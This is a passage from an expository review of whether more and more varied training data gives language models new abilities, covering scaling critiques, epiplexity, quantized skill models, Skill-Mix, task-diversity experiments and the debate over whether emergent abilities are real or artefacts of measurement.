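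The scores suggest that more text alone was not enough, but that later training could build on much of what models had learned from text. Open models show the same pattern. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports scores of 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 for agents built on an open language model, some with further reinforcement learning. None of the agents trained on the test games. They learned each game by trying short bursts of actions and keeping files of confirmed and rejected rules.

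### Copying people

Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* supporters of scaling like to cite, thinks language models have the wrong kind of data, however much of it they get. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go programs, accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that to go beyond people, a system must learn from experience, meaning data it generates by acting and observing the consequences.

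Silver and Sutton think human data has a ceiling because it contains human mistakes. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by experimenting, and a system that cannot do the same becomes what Silver and Sutton call an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Human ratings don't solve the problem. If an expert scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the system can never learn that a plan the expert dislikes would have worked. Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from the world, such as exam results, a patient's resting heart rate or the measured strength of a new material.

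Sutton put it more bluntly in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel. He said a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He argued that it has no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change the world, and that without a goal no answer is better than another. He also said it doesn't learn from surprises. Its weights stay the same when events contradict its output.

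Patel replied that imitation gives a model a sensible starting point for learning from experience. This matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. An untrained network that picks each of 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 will produce one particular answer about once in 10^94 attempts, so in practice it would never succeed. A model that has read enough mathematics to solve a problem once in a thousand attempts will soon produce a success it can learn from. Patel later added on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation is itself a very short form of reinforcement learning, in which each episode lasts one token.

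Sutton granted that developers could in principle start with human knowledge. But he expects researchers who do so to get attached to it and lose out, like those described in *The Bitter Lesson*. This is more a prediction about researchers than an argument about data, and so far it has not come true. The strongest mathematical systems began with human text, and they have proved things no human had. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 solved the cycle double cover conjecture, and according to Faisal, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude. Sutton had already exempted mathematics, arguing that it resembles planning and that only the physical world has to be learned from its consequences. The ARC-AGI-3 agents are harder for him to exempt because they make predictions, see them fail and change their plans, although they store what they learn in notes rather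 than in their weights. It is still unclear whether notes can replace lasting learning over months or years.

Someone who accepts the imitation argument should still expect new abilities from more data of one kind, provided the system collects that data by acting, as programs do when they play against themselves. Silver and Sutton say that human data has a ceiling, but they expect experience to have a much higher one. They cite, with some sympathy, the idea that pursuing a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce broad intelligence. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing this programme, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

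### Running out of text

Sutskever gave the argument that training data is running out its slogan, "peak data", at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He said that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". He also compared training data to a fossil fuel and said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* noted that the comparison is flawed because data, unlike oil, can be copied.

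This claim is about the supply of data. Sutskever did not say that text lacks anything, or that ten more internets would fail to bring new abilities, so someone could accept his whole argument from prediction and still expect pretraining to stall. He went further a year later, telling Patel in November 2025 that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything (also reported in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*). He thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise far worse than people do. More text would not fix that problem, which is close to the one Chollet describes.

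The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combined several of these doubts in their June 2024 essay *AI scaling myths*. They wrote that if models can do little beyond what their data shows them, more data will stop helping once the training data covers every task. They thought developers were already close to running out of good text. In their view, language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to general intelligence. They knew that programs had taught themselves Go, but expected self-generated data to work only in exceptional cases.

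OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that the gains since then did not come from pretraining alone, so their claim about "scaling alone" still stands. Their expectation about self-generated data seems to have held up much less well. DeepMind's theorem-proving system, AlphaProof, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people. Silver and Sutton recount that it then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. This thousandfold increase did not depend on how much text exists. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

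Repeating or paraphrasing a fixed collection of data brings diminishing returns, as Qin and colleagues found in their small models. Silver and Sutton expect an improving system to outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data, so the data has to become harder as the system improves. A proof checker helps because it keeps rejecting bad proofs however hard the problems become. But a checker is a fairly short program, and classical information theory seems to imply that running it cannot create new information.

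### Whether a model can know more than its data

The relevant theorem is the data processing inequality. Let W be some part of the world, X the data that someone has collected about it, and Y anything computed from X, such as a trained model or a pile of synthetic text. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No processing of X, however clever, can make Y more informative about W than X was. It seems to follow that a model cannot know more than its data, and that synthetic data is worthless.

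The theorem is correct, but it assumes an observer who can compute anything instantly. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. These rules determine the best way to play without stating it. A player facing four counters loses, because they must leave one, two or three, which the opponent then takes. A player facing five, six or seven can therefore win by leaving four, and a player facing eight loses because they must leave five, six or seven. The same pattern continues for larger piles, so the winning method is always to leave a multiple of four, which means starting by taking one counter. For an observer with unlimited computing power, this method contains no information beyond the rules. But someone who has read the rules and cannot work out all their consequences learns something when they discover the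 method.

Chess differs from this game mainly in size. Its rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but no computer could work through all the possibilities. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from the rules alone and played against itself, ended up with megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Finzi and colleagues use it as their main example of something classical theory cannot describe, since by that theory's measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

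They propose a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. Among all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data X, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the expected number of bits needed to store the data using the program, which is the loss summed over the whole dataset. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure a learner with that much computing time can extract. The second term, for P*, measures what still looks random to that learner. A string of coin flips and a string of identical letters both have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts each of them as well as anything can.

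On this measure, computation can create something to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 rounds, in each of which a rule set every cell's new colour based on its current colour and its neighbours' colours. They compared three equally short rules. The first produced simple repeating patterns that the model learned almost at once. The second produced apparent noise, and the model's loss never changed. The third produced shapes that travel and collide, and the model kept improving as it trained for longer. So the practical question about synthetic data is whether the process that generates it leaves patterns a model can find.

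A model can also need abilities that the source of its data never used. In Sutskever's example of the detective novel, the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, so only the reader has to reason from them. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this with random sequences of eight symbols. A table gave the probability of each symbol following each other symbol, and the researchers hid part of the table from the model. The program that generated the sequences only looked up probabilities, but the model also learned to estimate the hidden entries from the sequence so far. This small example refutes the general claim that imitation can yield only what the imitated process already does.

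The same chess games can teach a model more or less depending on the order in which they are written. When Finzi and colleagues put the moves first and the final position last, the model could follow the moves to get the position. When they put the final position first, the model had to work out how play might have reached it. This order was harder to predict, so loss was higher, but the model extracted more structure from the data. After some further training, it was about as good as the other model at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Lower loss did not bring greater ability here, which is a reason to be wary of using one to forecast the other across different datasets.

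For data that follows a scaling law, Finzi and colleagues also derive that, when computing power is plentiful, the total structure grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where D is the amount of data and β is the data exponent. With Besiroglu and colleagues' value of 0.37 for text, ten times the data yields about 4.3 times the structure. Each additional token adds less structure, but the total grows without limit. However, epiplexity counts bits of structure regardless of their content, so the extra bits could encode facts about minor celebrities as easily as a better method of reasoning.

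The data processing inequality still rules out learning facts that the data neither contain nor imply. A program trained only by playing Go cannot learn the height of Everest, however many games it plays. A model trained on everything ever written about friction cannot determine how slippery a particular wet cup is without data from seeing or handling that cup.

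## The view that new skills come from variety and recombination

A third group of researchers expects more data to bring new skills mainly when it contains new patterns or new combinations of familiar ones. On this view, a model that has read a million recipes would gain little from another million like them, but it might gain a lot from a thousand chemistry lessons. This would explain why collecting more web text worked so well, since larger crawls are also more varied.

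### Many small skills behind a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a short procedure, such as continuing a numbered list, and a network either has it or lacks it. They assume that networks learn the most often used pieces first, and that frequency of use falls as a power law. Rank the skills from most to least common, and skill number k helps to predict a random token with probability

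p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If α is 1, for example, text calls for the tenth skill a hundredth as often as for the first.

Suppose that the loss on a token is b when the network lacks the skill it needs and a when the network has it. A network that has learned the n most common skills then does badly only on tokens that need a rarer one. The frequencies of all the skills beyond n add up to an amount proportional to n^−α, so

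L − a ∝ n^−α

Each new skill lowers the loss slightly. Thousands of these small drops, each at a different point, together look like one smooth curve.

The amount of data comes in through one more assumption, that a network needs some fixed number of examples, τ, to learn any skill. A dataset of D tokens contains about D × p_k examples of skill k. The rarest skill the network learns is therefore the one for which D × p_n = τ, which gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Putting this into the formula for loss gives

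L − a ∝ D^−α/(α+1)

This is a scaling law with a data exponent of α/(α+1). With Besiroglu and colleagues' data exponent of 0.37 for text, ten times the data yields 4.3 times as many skills. Finzi and colleagues derived the same growth for learnable structure using a different method.

Suppose a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn. If an example appears once in every 10^8 tokens of ordinary text, a developer needs 10^11 tokens, a third of what GPT-3 trained on. If an example appears only once in every 10^11 tokens, the developer needs 10^14, about 70 times Chinchilla's training data. But if someone wrote 1,000 examples of the rarer skill, adding them to the smaller dataset might be enough. It might also fail, because the skill may depend on others that the model hasn't learned yet, and 1,000 examples by one writer are probably more alike than 1,000 found across the web.

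Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data that fitted its assumptions. Networks received 100 random bits and a label identifying one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions was odd or even, and the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. With more data, the networks went from failing to succeeding on one subtask after another, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

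Evidence that real text works this way is much weaker. In the Pythia models, a family of open language models, loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that skill frequencies fall with a slope of about −1.08 on logarithmic axes. To estimate the real frequencies, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways during training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. That allows a loss exponent anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44, a range so wide that the theory could hardly have failed the test.

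The formula predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for model size, from which the formula predicts 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for training time, with loss usually falling faster than the quantization model predicts. It proposes another model in which, with some training algorithms, the time needed to learn skill n grows only in proportion to n. Rare skills would then be learned sooner than their frequency suggests.

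Michaud and colleagues say that probably their "riskiest assumption" is that everything a model learns is discrete. Loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than just one. They say this could be because most tokens draw on several skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. If they are right that skills are discrete, though, a forecaster could estimate when a model will acquire a skill from how often that skill helps to predict text.

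### Combining skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) instead starts from the fact that understanding almost any passage requires several skills at once. For example, if a passage says that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, a reader needs grammar, a sense of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and protests to work out who "they" are.

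In Arora and Goyal's theory, an unknown process writes each passage by drawing k skills at random from a long list and producing text that requires all of them. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands the passage, and the theory assumes that the model's mistakes on them track its reducible loss. A lower average error would not by itself show that most skills had improved. But Arora and Goyal use a result about random graphs to prove that, because each passage involves a random set of skills, a small set of failed passages can't account for high error rates on many skills at once. Once loss is low enough, a model must therefore be competent at most skills.

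The proof extends to combinations of skills by joining passages in pairs. A joined passage involves 2k random skills, which can be counted as k random pairs, and the model fails on it at most twice as often as on a single passage. So when the reducible loss has halved, the model is at least as good at pairs of skills as it used to be at single ones. Under the scaling law used in the proof, halving the loss takes roughly ten times the scale, meaning a larger model as well as more data. The model reaches the same level on groups of four skills at roughly a hundred times the scale, and on groups of eight at roughly a thousand times.

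In their example, a model is good at each of 10,000 skills after training on 10^10 tokens. A larger model trained on 10^13 tokens would be good at most groups of eight skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such groups, so the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

Arora and Goyal's argument depends mostly on its assumptions. Scaling laws imply that models keep improving on text they have not seen. If that text is full of unseen combinations of skills, then models must be getting better at those combinations. The theory does not explain how a network combines skills, and real text does not mix skills at random, since tax law, for example, rarely appears in sonnets. Arora and Goyal state that the guarantee covers only text like the training text, and that even there the model may never learn some combinations.

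The theory also implies that, at the same loss, passages that need more skills at once teach those skills more effectively. A model should therefore learn more from a page of a university textbook than from a page of a children's reader.

### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the theory into a test called *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they drew k skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a short text on the topic that showed all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. When the researchers tried it themselves with four skills, they took an average of over seven minutes per question.

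Drawing the skills at random makes the test hard to pass from memory. A list of 1,000 skills contains (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / 24, or about 4 × 10^10, different groups of four, even without counting the choice of topic. Training text is unlikely to contain a short passage for each group.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which GPT-4, as the grader, gave each model full marks, counting the best of three attempts. In the strict version, the researchers dropped the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for any skill the model mentioned by name.

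| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, strict | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, strict | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 28 | 2 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 22 | 5 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
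| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5 | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

To check whether GPT-4 could have been copying, Yu and colleagues estimated from a large public collection of web text that a typical skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and a typical topic in at most 0.22%. At those rates, a given set of five skills and a given topic would occur together an average of about 0.07 times in 5 × 10^10 sentences. GPT-4 could therefore have seen at most 7% of the possible questions, but it answered 12% successfully, so more than a third of its successes must have been new to it. With six skills, the average falls to about 0.001, so nearly all of its successes must have been new.

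The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. It also depends on how much text GPT-4 was trained on, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. If the amount was ten times the estimate, the argument fails for five skills but still holds for six.

Grading is another weak point. LLaMA-2 gave its own answers full marks on 90% of two-skill questions, while GPT-4 gave them full marks on 28%. Human graders differed more from one another than their average grade differed from GPT-4's. But LLaMA-2 also rated GPT-4 highly, so GPT-4's lead does not depend on GPT-4 grading its own work.

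As with GPT-3, these results are better evidence about model size than about data, because the three LLaMA-2 models learned from the same text and the larger ones mostly did better. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) changed the data, giving two small models further training on texts that combined a few skills. When its examples had shown only one skill each, one of the models, Mistral-7B, got full marks on 43% of two-skill questions and 10% of three-skill questions. The researchers concluded that models can learn to combine skills by imitating examples, without reinforcement learning. They also tested whether the models could combine skills they had practised only one at a time.

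### Changing the variety and nothing else

Small experiments can control what a network sees far better than any study of web text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the network design behind today's language models, on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising the labels. The test used two characters the network had never seen, with arbitrary labels and four examples of each. Only a network that learned the labels from the sequence itself could score above 50%.

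Whether networks could do this depended on the statistics of the training data. They did better if the character to be labelled had often appeared earlier in the same sequence, just as an unusual name tends to recur within one news story. They also improved when the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored copies raised it to 12,800. Giving a character several possible labels and showing it in different people's handwriting helped too.

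As networks got better at learning from the sequence, they usually got worse at remembering labels from training. They managed both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural languages. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers often rebalance their datasets so that every category is equally common, which may remove the property that made language so useful. But the data were not enough by themselves, since recurrent networks, an older design, never beat chance after training on the same sequences.

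Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how much variety a network needs. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs, x, and an output, y = w·x plus noise, and had to predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of different tasks, M, but trained every network in their main comparison on 128 million sequences.

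A network could solve this by memorising all M lists and averaging the ones that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ π_i w_i, where π_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²)

Or it could work out the list from the examples, whether or not it had met that list before:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix, and X and y contain the inputs and outputs seen so far. The memorising method is the best possible on the training tasks, and the general method is the best possible on new ones.

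With up to about 64 tasks, networks memorised the tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards the general method. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks made networks better at new tasks, but somewhat below it, the extra sequences pushed them back towards memorising and made them worse at new tasks. This is the clearest evidence that more data can help or harm depending on its variety.

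It also complicates the argument that better prediction leads to understanding. Above the threshold, the networks became general by giving up a little accuracy on the tasks they had trained on, where memorising would have given a lower loss.

The required variety was modest, and doubling the length of the hidden list only roughly doubled the threshold, although the range of possible tasks grew exponentially. But a much smaller network reached its threshold at only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, presumably because it had less room to memorise, so enlarging a model may also require more varied data. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text, so it is hard to say whether a language model is above or below such a threshold. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes a related result with pictures of simple objects, in which models handled new combinations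 of attributes better after training on more colours.

### Variety against volume in 2026

If variety matters more than volume, a small varied dataset should work better than a large uniform one. *DIVE* (2026) found this for language models that use tools such as search engines. Training on 12,000 varied examples worked better for unfamiliar tools and tasks than training on 48,000 examples of online research that all used the same two tools. Adding more of the uniform examples mainly improved the routines those examples already contained.

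Other comparisons are less convincing. *Beyond Quantity* (2026) reports that coding models got worse as they trained on more examples from several existing datasets, while a more varied dataset kept helping up to 5,000 examples. But the datasets were produced in different ways and may also have differed in quality. In *Forge* (2026), training on ten kinds of optimisation problem gave a score of 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, against 53.0 for three kinds with 3.3 times as much data on each. That gap of 0.6 could easily be noise, though the paper calls it striking. Robot studies also disagree. *RynnValue* (2026) found that adding tasks kept helping after adding recordings of the same tasks had stopped helping, but *MESA* (2026) found no consistent gain from 736 extra tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), practice in more scenes helped in unseen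 scenes but not with unseen objects.

In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to click, drag and draw on a computer screen. They generated about 30 million examples with ordinary buttons and menus, and about 5 million each with text, tables, drawings and photographs. More training on any one kind of content soon stopped helping, but adding another kind gradually improved performance on the rest. Further training the finished model on clicks in common applications raised its score on one click-only test from 26% to 42%, but lowered its score on their broader test from 44% to 37%.

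Their broader test contains 33 detailed types of task. The generated training data covered 20 types, and the model solved at least one example of 27. It could, for instance, edit text inside a figure after learning about text and figures separately. The comparison is generous, because one success is enough for a type to count and because the figure of 20 leaves out another group's dataset that the model also trained on. Zhang and colleagues note in an appendix that learning to click on filled table cells does not teach a model to click on empty ones, and they describe generalisation to new combinations only as "limited".

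A study of models that read images seems at first to contradict them. In *Caption First, VQA Second*, Zou, Ge and colleagues (2026) replaced all the training questions and answers about pictures with captions, keeping the images and the number of tokens the same. The average score on general image tests hardly changed, from 0.602 to 0.597. When they instead generated new questions from captions, it was 0.605. They concluded that the variety of tasks matters less than how much information about the world the data contain.

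They then wrote captions that compared pairs of related images, which raised the number of distinct facts and relations per example from about 22 to 32. This improved the average on image tests from 0.593 to 0.602 and on text tests from 0.496 to 0.528. The gain on images is small, and the ordinary data had also reached 0.602 in the earlier experiment with about twice as many tokens, so volume still helped. Long descriptions of three or more images, which they had also designed to carry more information, lowered the score to 0.572.

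The two studies are compatible if variety means variety of content, in which case a dataset can have many task labels and very little variety. Turning "a dog runs across the grass" into a question about which animal is running adds a task but gives a model nothing new to learn. A table or a freehand drawing, however, contains patterns that a page of buttons does not.

### What counts as a skill, and what counts as new

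Critics can object that researchers decide what a skill is after seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues' data cover 20 of 33 task types on a detailed list, but on their coarser list the training data have 11 types and the test has 12. The same model has therefore learned several new skills by the detailed list and perhaps one by the coarser list. Michaud and colleagues had to choose how many groups to sort their tokens into, and Arora and Goyal deliberately leave "skill" undefined. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) describes several definitions of how skills emerge, some of which make the process gradual and others abrupt.

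Without an agreed list of skills, a supporter of this view can attribute any success to recombination and any failure to a missing skill. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their list before the test, and Raventós and colleagues by generating every task themselves. The best evidence for this view therefore comes from rather artificial settings.

Supporters of plain scaling can also accept most of this view. In the quantization model, 10^14 tokens of ordinary text teach the rare skill without anyone having to identify it in advance. They would disagree mainly about efficiency, since targeted examples reduce the amount of data needed only for skills that someone has thought to target. The two views differ more over data with few rare patterns, because collecting more of it may never add anything unfamiliar.

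Whether a recombination counts as new depends partly on how hard it was to find. A model that solves a combination absent from its data goes modestly beyond that data. In Skill-Mix, however, a model asked to show five skills has four sentences to do it in, so only one sentence has to show two skills. At the other extreme, engineers can build any digital circuit from a single type of logic gate, yet a processor is still a new idea. Most of the difficulty in designing one lies in choosing among the countless possible arrangements of gates. Skill-Mix doesn't test that kind of choice, because the prompt specifies which skills to combine.

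## Are sudden gains in language models real or made by the measurement?

People who disagree about what counts as a skill also disagree about whether language models gain skills suddenly. This dispute is about the first sense of "new", an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. If abilities appear without warning, nobody can use today's models to predict what the next ones will do. But if the jumps come from how researchers score the models, the abilities may have been growing gradually.

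### The reported jumps

In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected examples from five families of language models. In each case, performance stayed close to random guessing across several model sizes and then rose well above it. They also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. By their lists, 67 tasks showed such a jump, 58 improved smoothly, 45 were too hard for every model, and the other 40 fitted none of these patterns. Two of the researchers judged the tasks by eye, and they acknowledge that "near-random" is a subjective standard.

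The table gives the scale at which some of the abilities first appeared.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10^23 |
| Beating chance on the MMLU exam | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 |
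| Choosing true answers over popular falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows that a flat curve can be misleading. GPT-3 failed at this task, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a Google model with the same general design, then succeeded with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

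Wei and colleagues plotted scores against computation and model size but not against data, because many developers train every size of model on the same amount of text. But one of their comparisons suggests that data matter. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, although it was smaller than either and used less computation. It was trained on more code and more foreign-language text than LaMDA. Its design also differed in some details, so the training data may not fully explain the result.

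### How a score can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

accuracy ≈ p^L

The errors are not really independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves. For an answer of 20 tokens, it gives these results:

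| Tokens right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.4 | 67% |

If an answer is 20 tokens long and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 90% adds 11 percentage points to the share of fully correct answers, while raising it from 90% to 98% adds 55. The size of the test matters too. At 60% per-token accuracy, only about one answer in 27,000 is fully correct, so a model will almost certainly score zero on a 1,000-question test.

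Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the measurement produces sudden gains, using GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

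They then looked at which scores produced the jumps reported on BIG-Bench. Over 92% came from either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. That percentage is harder to interpret without the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two scores. More convincingly, they rescored LaMDA's answers on some of the multiple-choice tasks using the probabilities it had given to the options, and its jumps disappeared.

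They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply at a certain size. In another experiment, transformers got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters as they grew, but a jump appeared when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly. The same scoring produced a jump in an older type of network that classified handwritten digits.

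This shows that a jump in a score does not prove a jump in the model's abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that real jumps never happen. All-or-nothing scores are also sometimes the ones that matter. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer fell with scale even while accuracy stayed flat, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But on the three of these tasks that were multiple-choice, the loss on the wrong answers fell too, and the two losses diverged only at about the scale where accuracy rose. The falling loss in the smaller models was therefore not evidence that they were learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

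### Abilities that start at a threshold

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for sudden gains that would remain under a different scoring method. They trained over 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they had reached it with more parameters or more data.

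On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam of the same type, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so only the start of the improvement was sudden.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability the model gave the right option, and the threshold remained. They also used the Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The score improved before the threshold, but it can improve without any knowledge of the subject. With four options, a model that puts 100% on a random option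 scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The models did no better than 0.75 until loss reached 2.2, so the earlier improvement may only mean that they had become less confident in their guesses.

This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump, but it is narrow because the researchers used the continuous scores only on the two exams, which are much alike. Smaller models also often fail multiple-choice tests because they haven't learned the format. That can't fully explain the jumps here, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved smoothly from the start.

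The experiment also gives better evidence about the effect of data than the comparisons in Wei and colleagues' survey. Models with up to 6 billion parameters stayed near chance on the four harder tests when trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer. Scores began to rise once longer runs, on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture, brought the loss below 2.2. More text of the same kind therefore seems to have produced an ability that less text had not, although the longer runs also used more computation.

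### Runs that succeed or fail

Most scaling charts show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. They output their answers in reverse and had markers for lining up the digits, which makes addition easier for a transformer.

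At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers well and others could barely do it at all, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. A researcher who trained one network at each size could still see a sudden jump at whatever size a run first happened to succeed. With different seeds, the jump could appear at a smaller or larger size, or the curve could be fairly smooth.

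The runs still split into two groups, successes and failures, when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. So the difference between success and failure was real, but the size at which a single chart shows a jump was partly luck. There was also a true minimum size, as successful runs first appeared in networks with three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

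They found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Training these models from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they randomised the last layers of a finished model 80 times and retrained it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. In the 500-million-parameter version, most runs failed when the questions made up 5% of the data. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all reached roughly chance or better. But the groups differed mainly in whether the model gave a valid answer, so the experiment mostly measures whether the model learned the answer format. A model three times larger succeeded every time at 10%, though it also made five passes through the data, while the smaller one made two.

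A third experiment varied the training data. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and one based on word order. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of these favoured the structural rule, some runs learned it and others learned the word-order rule. Raising this share made runs more likely to learn the structural rule, but even at 100% some learned the wrong one. The researchers suspect this was because the sentences were not varied enough.

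Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models at the moment an ability appears. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability that models assigned to the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models usually learned the task sooner. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did.

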